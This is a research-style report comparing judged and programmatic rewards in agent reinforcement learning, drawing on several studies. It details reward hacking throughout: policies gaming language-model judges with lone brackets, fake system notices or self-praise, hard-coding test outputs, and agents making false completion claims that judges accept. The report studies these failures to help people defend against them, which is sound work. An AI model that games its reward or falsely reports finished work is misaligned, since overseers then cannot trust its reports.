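# Behaviors agents learn under judged rewards that programmatic rewards do not teach

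## What does each kind of reward see of an agent's work?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as calling a tool, clicking on a screen or editing a file. It reads the result of each action before taking the next, and writes a closing message when it stops. Developers improve agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks the result, such as a set of unit tests or a database query, or from a second language model that reads the work and grades it.

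Training on either judged or programmatic rewards can raise an agent's success rate. It also shapes the agent's habits, such as how readily it announces that it has finished, how long and polished its closing message is, whether it checks its own work, and how widely it explores before settling on an approach. Which habits it learns depends largely on which parts of its work can affect the reward.

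### From a score to a changed model

The model under training is usually called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything it has read so far. A trajectory is everything an agent does in one attempt. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a study of language models that grade customer-service agents, divides a trajectory into the goal, a series of steps and a final reply. Each step contains a thought, a tool call and the tool's output. The final reply, in which the agent says what it did, is its final report.

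The state of the environment after the agent stops, including its files, database rows and settings, also matters, but the trajectory records it only in part. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log of actions that shows the agent attempted an edit, when only the file itself shows whether the edit persisted.

For agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI), Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, describe the typical reward as a single number at the end of 50 to 200 steps, 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. Most of the leading systems turn that number into an update with a policy-gradient rule:

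change in the policy ∝ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ after the history hₜ, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes this action more likely. The advantage Aₜ sets how far to move and which way. When the only score arrives at the end, the simplest advantage is the attempt's score minus the average score of a group of attempts at the same task, and it is the same for every step. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. The algorithm then makes every choice in the successful attempt more likely, including the wasted clicks, so flaws in that attempt can also become more common.

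### The asymmetry between the two rewards

A programmatic reward is a score that code computes from the result, and the code is the checker. A judged reward is a score that a language model, the judge, gives after reading the answer, the trajectory or screenshots. Write s for the final state, g for the task, and v for whatever part of the attempt the developer passes to the judge. In the plainest case:

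programmatic reward: R = C(s)

judged reward: R = J(g, v)

Suppose two attempts end in the same state s. One closes with "Done." and the other with three confident paragraphs about tests that the agent never ran. The programmatic reward C(s) is the same for both, but the judged reward J(g, v) can differ if v contains the report.

The consequence for training follows from the update rule. The agent writes its report m after its last action, when the state no longer changes, so under a state-only checker the advantage A does not depend on m. Averaged over all the reports that the policy might have written, the push on the report is

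Σₘ π(m | h) · A · ∇ log π(m | h) = A · ∇ Σₘ π(m | h) = A · ∇1 = 0

since the probabilities of all possible reports always add up to one. The checker therefore exerts no systematic pressure on the wording. Under a judge that reads m, A varies with m and the sum no longer vanishes. Reports that score above average gain probability, and the arithmetic is the same whether they score well because the work is better or because they sound better.

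The zero is an average, though, and training uses finite batches. Some phrasing will happen to appear at the end of more of the successful attempts in a batch and be slightly reinforced by chance. The same weights also produce both the actions and the prose, so an update that changes how the agent works can change how it writes, even when the reward does not depend on the writing. The argument also does not apply to the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts, because that reasoning influences the state.

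Many checkers also read some of the report. Answering a question doesn't change a database, so the code has to look for the answer in the text. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and its relatives score both the final database state and the replies to the user. Even then, the code typically checks the reply only for a name or a number.

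A reward labeled a "verifier" can also involve a judge. The system of Sun and colleagues runs code to read files and databases, then uses a model for visual or semantic comparisons. Chuang and colleagues at PayPal use no database. One language model infers from the full conversation record what the database would contain, and another compares that inferred state with the expected one. They report more than 90% agreement between the judge and human experts. They say that by "verifiable" they mean structured and auditable, and under the definitions above, their reward is a judged reward.

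### What a judge reads depends on who sets it up

The simplest judge gets only the request and the final answer, so, like the state checker, it misses part of the agent's work. It cannot distinguish two attempts that end in the same reply, however different the steps behind them. Mohammadi measured how this affects apparent accuracy, using a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the procedure. Mohammadi injected single faults into correct runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, and asked a model with 14 billion parameters to flag faulty runs. On the four fault types that left the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the fault-free originals exactly as often, so it had not detected any of these faults.

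The same model did far better when it could see every step and was told to check each one, flagging all 200 of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. Part of the improvement came from the instruction. When the model could see every step but was asked to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

A check of the final state would catch a refund of the wrong amount and pass a refund of the right amount that skipped the eligibility check. The advantage of the step-reading judge on such procedural faults is real, but the size of it comes from one simulated desk and from faults that the researcher chose. When the 14B model itself worked the desk for 60 episodes, the rule-based checker flagged 13, and all of them were cases of stopping early, a fault that does show in the reply. (The rules could not detect two of the six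 fault types, so other errors may have gone uncounted.)

A judge can also read an agent's report without checking it. One of Mohammadi's faults adds an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records. The step-checking judge caught one of the four invented sentences in all 8 runs that contained it, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined. In several of the misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its written rationale and accepted it.

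Full-trajectory judges are common in benchmarks. For GUI tasks, the judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) includes the instruction and the whole trajectory, tells the model to look for errors and inconsistencies, and asks for a verdict of true or false. Such a judge reads the agent's account of its work alongside the work itself. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges of web agents accepted more failed runs after the researchers rewrote only the agents' reasoning, leaving actions and observations unchanged. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists other weaknesses in judges that compare two trajectories, including preferring the longer one regardless of what the extra steps add and failing to notice that the agent passed wrong values to a tool.

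When an agent works on a screen, the judge usually sees screenshots, and rarely all of them. One recent judge uses the last five by default. Sun and colleagues found that adding more improved its accuracy on difficult cases but made little difference on the full set. Even a judge that sees every screenshot can miss that the application never saved a change, because the screenshots can all look correct.

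A judge may also work from a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, that it marks as met or not met. A rubric specifies which questions the judge answers but not what evidence it may use. Sun and colleagues add a rule about evidence. They distinguish attested evidence, such as a file read or a screenshot taken after the action, from asserted evidence, such as the agent's closing message. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can't mark a criterion as met on that evidence alone. Few judges follow so strict a rule, and without one, a judge may treat a fluent completion claim, a statement by the agent that all or part of the task is done, as evidence that the work was done.

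### One small task under both rewards

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) used a coding agent to build working copies of 149 websites, each with its own database, and to generate 7,400 tasks that code could check. On the copy of an apartment-rental site, one task is to sort the listings for Columbus, Ohio, by price from low to high and give the name and minimum monthly price of the first. Sorting a page changes nothing in the database, so the checker has to test the agent's answer. A short program queries the database for the cheapest listing, Reed-Hill Apartments, and generates a test that passes only if the answer includes that string.

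An agent that sorts the list and copies the first name passes the check, and any competent judge would pass it too. If the agent forgets to sort and reports whichever listing the page showed first, the checker rejects the answer because the expected string is missing. A judge that reads only the answer gets a plausible name and rent, and cannot tell that a cheaper flat exists. A judge that reads screenshots might or might not notice that the list is unsorted. Accepting a wrong result is called a false positive, and Chae and colleagues describe this kind of error in an earlier system with a vision-language judge. The judge could record a success even though the agent had not reached the intended page, because the page it was on held relevant-looking information.

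The checker also makes errors. If the agent sorts correctly but writes "Reed Hill" without the hyphen, an exact string match rejects a right answer, which is a false negative. A judge would almost certainly accept it. If the agent skips the sorting and pastes the name of every listing in Columbus into its reply, the checker accepts the reply because it contains the required string. Whether the agent singled out one listing is a blind spot, meaning a property of the result that a checker does not test or tests wrongly. The price would be another blind spot if the checker tested only for the name.

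Finally, suppose the agent puts the correct name in a tidy table, below a paragraph about the filters it applied, and says it double-checked everything. The string match scores this the same as the bare name, but a judge may well score it higher. A judge has a style preference if it tends to reward some wording, format, tone or length regardless of substance. An agent in training can exploit a style preference just as it can exploit a blind spot. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called gaming, or reward hacking, under either kind of reward.

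### How often each reward is right

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of programmatic checkers and a language-model judge on agent work. Its benchmark has 1,000 desktop tasks across 33 applications, with a checker written for each application. Human annotators graded finished trajectories from a sample of 120 tasks, and the checkers and the judge scored the same trajectories using the same checklist. The checkers matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, while the judge matched it on 95. On individual checklist items, the checkers agreed with the annotators 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. The gap is wider for whole tasks because tasks average about seven checks, and a single wrong item can change the verdict on a task.

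Wei and colleagues give two reasons for the judge's errors. First, important mistakes on a dense screen are often tiny. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell when they belong in two adjacent cells, the screenshot looks nearly right, but code that opens the workbook can read exactly what each cell contains. Second, in terminal-heavy work the decisive evidence may be an error line that has scrolled out of view or a file that does not exist, and a screenshot shows only one window at one moment. The judge made these errors even though it read the agent's reasoning and actions to pick the steps likely to hold evidence, opened those screenshots, and could fetch more. This method also let the agent's own account influence which evidence the judge looked at.

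The checkers' lead over the judge would have been smaller without repairs, or with the tasks the benchmark leaves out. Wei and colleagues had already repaired their checkers by running an agent on 450 easy tasks, comparing the checkers' verdicts with a model's, and tracing the disagreements. The checker was at fault in 76 of the 159 tasks with a disagreement, and the process fixed 68 of those. In one case, a photo application kept its tags in a different database file from the one the checker queried, so the checker wrongly failed the agent on four of ten criteria. The checkers agreed with the humans on 85.2% of the comparison set before repair and 94.1% after. The judge agreed on 95 of 120, or 79.2%, so the checkers led by six points before repair and about 15 after. The benchmark also leaves out 17 tasks that code could not fully verify, for example because it could not tell whether an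 arrow in a diagram connects the intended boxes. A judge with a screenshot would have had the advantage on those.

Scripts that a model writes on the spot, without such repair, do little better than a judge. Sun and colleagues compared both with their own verifier, which explores the machine using screenshots and code, in three environments. The agents, the judge and the script writer all ran on the same Gemini model. The table gives accuracy and the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong results that the reward accepts.

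| Environment | Screenshot judge | Generated checker | Exploring verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% / 15.4% | 82.4% / 16.9% | 90.5% / 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% / 27.9% | 75.9% / 25.9% | 79.5% / 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% / 24.8% | 76.9% / 21.7% | 86.4% / 5.4% |

The generated checkers are a few points more accurate than the judge in each environment, but on the phone tasks they accept slightly more wrong results. Scripts written without first inspecting the application can query the wrong place. The exploring verifier's false-positive rate is low partly because it reaches no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, and these count as rejections. The reference labels come from the benchmarks' official evaluators, which are also checkers, so the labels would miss any error that the official code misses.

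Judges differ from one another as much as they differ from code. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, needed a reward for 20,000 desktop tasks and considered it infeasible to write a state check for each, so they tried two published judges on 500 of them. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a vision-language model from Alibaba, attempted the tasks, and experts double-checked the judges' verdicts. ZeroGUI, which queries a model several times about the screenshots and takes a vote, agreed with the experts on 76.6% of tasks. WebJudge, which works in three stages, agreed on 90.0%. Bu and colleagues then built their own version, in which one model lists the milestones a task requires, another describes what changed between each pair of consecutive screenshots, and a reasoning model compares the two lists and returns 1 or 0. They attribute WebJudge's higher agreement to this division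 into steps. However, the reasoning model works from descriptions of the screens, so it misses any detail they omit. Because the experts were reviewing verdicts already made, the agreement rates may also be somewhat too high.

Overall agreement is not enough to assess a judge used for training. WebJudge's 90% agreement came with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only about 77%. This happens when one outcome is much rarer than the other and most of the agreement comes from the common one, and neither figure gives the false-positive rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the chance of a false acceptance as Pr(W) · Pr(V | W), where W is wrong work and V is acceptance by the verifier. High overall accuracy can hide a high Pr(V | W). For example, if a policy is right nine times in ten, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but rewards every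 failure. A high F1 score can also hide a judge that rejects almost everything. An 8-billion-parameter judge in Mohammadi's study flagged 397 of 400 runs as faulty, including all 100 clean ones, but still had an F1 of 0.85 because three quarters of the runs contained a fault.

Automatic checks can also be wrong. Four graduate students examined 30 instances from the recreated websites and found that the check was correct in only 76% of them. The most common cause of errors was a database reset that refilled the site with different random data, so the expected answer no longer matched the page. Such errors are easy to find by running the validation program again.

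The human verdicts behind these percentages can also be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert re-examined 30 web-agent runs that annotators for an established benchmark had marked as successes, and found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. Automatic verifiers agreed with people even less on how well the agent had worked than on whether it had succeeded, and judges that read the whole trajectory often have to assess how well it worked.

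## How does a reward teach a habit nobody asked for?

Some errors in a reward have no effect on training. The update rule changes the probability of choices that appear in the sampled attempts, so it cannot reinforce a flaw that the policy never produces, even if the judge or checker would always accept it. A flaw that the policy produces often and the reward always rejects becomes rarer. An unwanted habit spreads when the policy already shows it occasionally and the reward accepts it often enough.

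### Propensity times acceptance

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, combine the two conditions into one number, a flaw's exposure. Exposure is the flaw's propensity, or how often the policy produces it before training rewards it, multiplied by the reward's false-positive rate for that flaw. The result is the share of all responses that will show the flaw and be rewarded for it at the start of training. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step, 256 in their runs, gives the expected number of responses per step that are rewarded for the flaw.

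Take two ways of answering a math problem without solving it. In the first, the policy writes that its advanced algorithm has analyzed the problem and the answer is correct. In the second, it writes that the answer is correct and follows from certain theorems, and stops there. One judge in the study accepted the first kind of answer 61% of the time and the second 90%. Suppose the policy writes the first in 2% of its responses and the second in 1%. Then each step contains, on average:

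advanced algorithm: 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewarded responses

unnamed theorems: 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 rewarded responses

The algorithm answer is rewarded more often than the theorems, although a developer who audited only the judge would worry most about the theorems. The algorithm answer's lead also tends to grow, because each update makes the rewarded behavior slightly more common in the next batch.

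### What one accepted answer is worth

How far a reward moves the policy depends on the rewards for the other answers to the same prompt. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek. It divides the advantage from the previous section, the reward minus the group's average, by the group's standard deviation.

For a group of eight answers with pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage has a simple form. Let q be the share of the eight that the reward accepts. The average reward is then q. The 8q accepted answers lie 1 − q above the average and the 8(1 − q) rejected answers lie q below it, so the squared deviations add up to

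8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q² = 8q(1 − q)

Dividing by 7, as the usual sample formula does, gives the variance, and its square root is the standard deviation. An accepted answer therefore has the advantage

A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
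| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

When the policy can hardly ever solve a prompt, a flawed answer that the judge accepts is likely to be the only accepted one, and it gets 2.47. The same flawed answer gets 0.54 on an easy prompt, where it shares the credit with five correct answers.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the size of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. The update is therefore largest when the group splits evenly, not when the prompt is hard. (They divide by 8 where the formula above divides by 7, which makes every advantage about 7% larger.) On a hard prompt, though, the whole positive part of the update goes to one answer. If the judge rewarded that answer by fluke, the group reinforces nothing else.

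Bay and Yearick also analyze groups in which all eight answers get the same reward. The rewards then have a standard deviation of zero, and the group produces no update. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 math problems, they calculate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. So one false acceptance on a problem the policy can't solve makes a group produce an update it otherwise wouldn't, and that update teaches only the flaw.

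Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this effect but does not create it. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, leaves the division out. An answer then has an advantage of 0.875 if it is the only one accepted in its group and 0.25 if it is one of six, a ratio of 3.5 instead of 4.6.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on math problems with whole-number answers. The model wrote one response per attempt and had no tools. A language-model judge compared each response with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of response that contain no solution, including a lone "{", random characters, a fake system notice, and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

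They measured both factors before training. To get false-positive rates, they gave each of seven judges a fixed string of each kind as the answer to 471 problems and counted how many it accepted. The model almost never produced these responses (19 times in 174,760), so they raised its propensity by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the flawed strings. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these proportions rotated across three starting policies so that every kind appeared at every proportion. Propensity therefore varied independently of what the judges accept.

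Of the 36 main runs, 24 cover every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies. Another nine use three other judges on hard problems, and the last three are controls without planted flaws. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once the share of test answers that were wrong, showed the flaw and still passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

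Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the agent first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2, and in 5 it had neither. No exploitation occurred in the control runs. The researchers recorded every exposure score before training, so they could not have adjusted the scores to match the flaws that agents exploited first.

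False-positive rates still help predict whether a policy will exploit a given flaw at all. The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks an exploited flaw above an unexploited one. In the 24 core runs, it was 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. It was 0.379 for a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, which is worse than guessing. One judge, fine-tuned for checking answers, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's ordinary answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three hard-problem runs. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.933, and the policy exploited it once. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. An accuracy test of ordinary answers contains no lone brackets, so it cannot reveal this weakness.

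The step at which a flaw took off was also roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, as one would expect if takeoff requires a fairly fixed number of rewards. Each flaw that took off had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses beforehand. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step took off in the 300 steps of a main run.

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no run was exploited, even with flaws whose exposure was as high as 9.4. The advantage formula explains part of this difference. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so the advantage of each accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

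A second part comes from the rejections. If a judge accepts a flaw with probability f, the flaw's expected advantage is proportional to

f(1 − q) − (1 − f)q = f − q

so a flaw gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in the group. With f = 0.61, the algorithm answer gains on hard problems, where q is about 0.2, and slowly loses on easy problems, where q is about 0.64. (The hard and easy sets also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.)

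### Patching one flaw, and what comes after the first

If exposure determines which flaw wins, blocking the winner should let the flaw with the next-highest exposure win, while blocking a flaw that only looks dangerous should change little. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions, then repeated four of the hard-problem runs with a fixed rule rejecting one flaw, as if a developer had patched the judge. In two runs they blocked the flaw with the highest false-positive rate, and the same flaw won as before. In the other two they blocked the winner, and in one of these the flaw with the next-highest exposure won, as predicted.

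In the fourth run, the flaw that ranked third won. The predicted winner was a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, compared with 26% for everything the policy wrote. Because these rates were so close, the rewards barely reinforced the notice. Exposure correctly predicted three of the four winners, while the false-positive rate predicted none. Blocking a winner helped little, delaying the first takeover by only 10 and 20 steps.

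In the main runs, planted flaws made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would leave in by accident. Six further runs used only two flaws each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one flaw was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. The flaw with the higher exposure won all six runs. In four, as in the worked example above, the winner was the more common flaw. In the other two, the winner was slightly less common, but the judge accepted it three times as often. These runs test the product directly, but only on selected cases. The researchers trained only on starting policies where exposure and the opposing factor clearly disagreed, and they dropped one pairing because the disagreement was unstable.

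Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts which flaw takes over first but not necessarily which one dominates at the end. In three of the six two-flaw runs, the flaw that lost at first had replaced the winner by step 300, although its starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. In each case the judge accepted it more often than the first winner. The reversal happens because q in the expression f − q changes during training. Early on, q is the judge's acceptance rate for ordinary attempts. Once the first flaw fills most of each group, q approaches that flaw's own acceptance rate, and the flaw's expected advantage falls to about zero. A second flaw with f = 0.90 still gains when q is 0.61, provided the policy hasn't stopped producing it. In one run the policy had stopped, and the first winner remained dominant. As training continues, propensity matters less and the false-positive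 rate matters more, so a long run could end with a habit that an early inspection would miss.

These results come from one small policy, 300 steps and 14 known flaws, with propensities that the researchers set by hand. But policies also find such flaws without help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had started giving answers of fewer than 30 tokens, with phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, kept accepting them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy trained against a fine-tuned verifier learned to output a single "{" or long gibberish, again without planted examples.

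### How rare is rare enough?

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training, tests whether a behavior can be too unlikely for a model to learn. To isolate the effect of likelihood, the researchers fixed the acceptance rate at 100%. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, secretly rewarded one particular word, and counted the training steps until half of the stories contained it.

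| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that a behavior can be learned however low its rate, though a lower rate makes it take longer. In a longer run, every word in the table would count as having taken over. The figures for the rarest words are imprecise. The published shares are all consistent with a sample of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once and "Copper" twice.

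This fits with Lyu's lower limit of 1.92 if that figure is specific to 300-step runs with a low learning rate. The starting model matters too. EleutherAI, an open AI research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that hacking was harder than expected to elicit by reinforcement learning. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another, which this report calls a low propensity. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily.

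The starting hack rate alone is a poor predictor of when hacking will take over, though. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 coding runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using programmatic rewards with a deliberate loophole. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the point where half of their responses were hacks. Changing the learning rate, problem order or number of attempts per problem substantially changed when the same starting policy reached that point, and repeated runs of one recipe also differed. Policies tended to reach it sooner with more attempts per problem, presumably because a rare hack is then more likely to appear at least once.

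Both the difficulty of the problems and their order can affect when hacking begins. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), hacking began about 70 steps later on average when the coding dataset was easier. But Deng and colleagues found that ordering problems from easy to difficult, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest that this is because the difficult problems then fall together late in training, when correct solutions are scarce and compete little with a hack the policy has already found.

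One of their observations also limits what exposure can count. When passing the tests visible in the prompt was enough to earn the full reward, the most common flawed programs that passed were wrong solutions that happened to get the visible cases right. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate. A plausible reason is that the policy can reuse hard-coding on the next problem, whereas an accidental pass on one problem does little to help it pass another. If so, exposure would have to count reusable behaviors, and deciding which behaviors are reusable requires judgment.

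### When the judge likes a style

A lone bracket replaces the answer. A style preference is different, because the policy can satisfy it and still do the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL to study this case. Real judges have many overlapping preferences and nobody knows the true quality of each answer, so the researchers planted one known preference and kept it separate from the rest of the score:

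training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean judge scores the response against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge sets the bonus to 1 if it detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words (lexical), blessings or warm closing phrases (tone), statements praising the response itself (self-praise), and a fixed response structure (format). The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, again giving single responses without tools. It trained with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one on following instructions and one on health questions. "Clean" means only that the researchers added no bonus. The clean judge is a language model with biases of its own, though its scores differed from human ones by only 0.095 on average in a small check by two of the paper's authors.

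Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations, where the training reward kept rising while the clean score fell or stalled. Wang and colleagues dated the start of gaming to the step when the gap between the two rewards and the frequency of the feature among top-scoring responses had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result. The table gives that step and each model's score on a benchmark for its task (the strict score on IFBench for instructions, HealthBench for health). Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

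| Prompts | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Task score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | none | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | tone | no gaming | – | – |
| Health | none | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
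| Health | lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | format | no gaming | – | – |

The researchers explain the differences in onset with an odds ratio they call discoverability. It is the odds that a response that is good at the task shows the planted feature, divided by the odds that a bad one does, measured over the first 60 training steps, before any gaming. A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in good responses. Self-praise was more common in bad responses on both sets of prompts and took longest to emerge. Features that accompanied good responses were already becoming more common for legitimate reasons, and the bonus increased them further.

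On each set of prompts, gaming started later for preferences with lower odds ratios. This pattern rests on six data points, and the measure is noisy. For the lexical preference on health questions, the odds ratio was 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87 when the researchers changed only the size of the bonus, a wider spread than some of the differences between preferences. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues point to rarity as the reason two combinations showed no gaming, since a model seldom offers a blessing when following formatting instructions or forces a medical answer into a rigid template. This is the propensity condition again. They didn't extend those runs to see whether gaming would eventually appear.

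Once gaming had begun, most preferences spread quickly, with the feature's frequency rising by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Wang and colleagues call this exploitability. The format preference on instructions spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it managed the lexical one in 100% of 300 trials, tone in 98.67%, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%. A habit that is hard for the policy to perform spreads slowly even when the judge rewards it every time. The size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the habit spread. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A larger bonus did make gaming start earlier, at step 70 instead of step 133 for the lexical preference on health questions.

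Every gamed model did worse on its own task than the model trained without a bonus. Self-praise emerged last on both sets of prompts and hurt performance the most, leaving the model well below where it had started. Results on general benchmarks were less clear. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare pairs of answers, the model trained to praise itself on instructions scored 10.5, and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the same preferences that the gamed models had learned to satisfy. If so, a developer who checks for gaming with another judge may see the gamed model's score improve.

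### Why easy tasks do not protect against style

The bonus in CHERRL adds to the score, and even a small bonus can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a graded judge reads eight attempts that all solved the task. It gives seven of them 0.90 and the eighth 0.95, because the eighth closes with a more confident paragraph. The average is 0.906 and the standard deviation is 0.018, so the eighth attempt has an advantage of 2.47, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantage if nothing else varied. A pass-or-fail checker would have given all eight attempts the same reward, so the model would have learned nothing from the group.

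In practice something else usually varies too, which is probably why a larger bonus helped CHERRL's preferences emerge sooner. But the calculation suggests that style affects training most when the attempts are otherwise equally good, including on tasks the policy has already mastered. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, would give the eighth attempt an advantage of only 0.04.

Another of Prime Intellect's experiments on the same 1-billion-parameter model supports this. The model was asked to write a short text that followed a list of formatting rules, and its score also included a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When the model had to meet every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did, half of its responses contained "silver" by step 38. When it had to meet only one easy rule, it earned the maximum visible reward from the start, and the word took over by step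 47. The word took over most slowly, at step 77, when there were seven rules with partial credit and the model could still improve gradually. When the task was very hard or very easy, the hidden word was the main source of differences in score between attempts.

The apparent conflict with Lyu's runs, in which easy problems were safe, comes from a difference between the flaws. A lone "{" replaces a correct answer and can earn at most the same reward, so a policy that usually solves the problem gains nothing from it. The word "silver" can be added to a correct answer to earn extra reward. Easy tasks therefore protect against flaws that reward a substitute for the work, but not against flaws that reward additions to it. A judge's preference for confident or well-formatted reports is a flaw of the second kind.

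### From single answers to agents

Lyu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, that write a single response without calling tools, changing files or reporting on earlier actions. Applying their results to agents is an inference, although the arithmetic of GRPO is the same in both settings.

The completion claim is the clearest candidate for a high-propensity behavior, since nearly every trajectory ends with one. Suppose an agent fails half of its attempts and claims success in 80% of those failures, so that 40% of its trajectories end in a false claim. The screenshot judge that Sun and colleagues tested on desktop tasks accepted 27.9% of wrong results. If it accepted false claims at the same rate, 256 attempts would include about 29 rewarded false claims, nine times the exposure of the algorithm answer in the worked example. The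 agent's two rates are invented, but they would have to be far too high for false claims to be as rare as Lyu's planted strings.

High exposure would not make false claims spread on every task. When half the attempts succeed and the judge recognizes them, a false claim earns less on average than other attempts, so training discourages it. When every attempt fails, the judge accepts 27.9% of the failures that claim success and presumably almost none of those that admit failure, so training favors false claims. As with Lyu's hard problems, the risk would be greatest on tasks the agent can't yet do.

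CHERRL's odds ratios suggest the same, because features that accompany good work emerged early, and successful attempts nearly always end with a completion claim. However, training strengthens a behavior only if some attempts in a group show it and others do not. If an agent already claims success at the end of every attempt, the judge has no candid report to mark down, so training cannot amplify the habit. In that case the agent would have brought the habit from its earlier training, and the judge's error would be failing to remove it.

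## Which reward makes an agent explore, retry and check its work?

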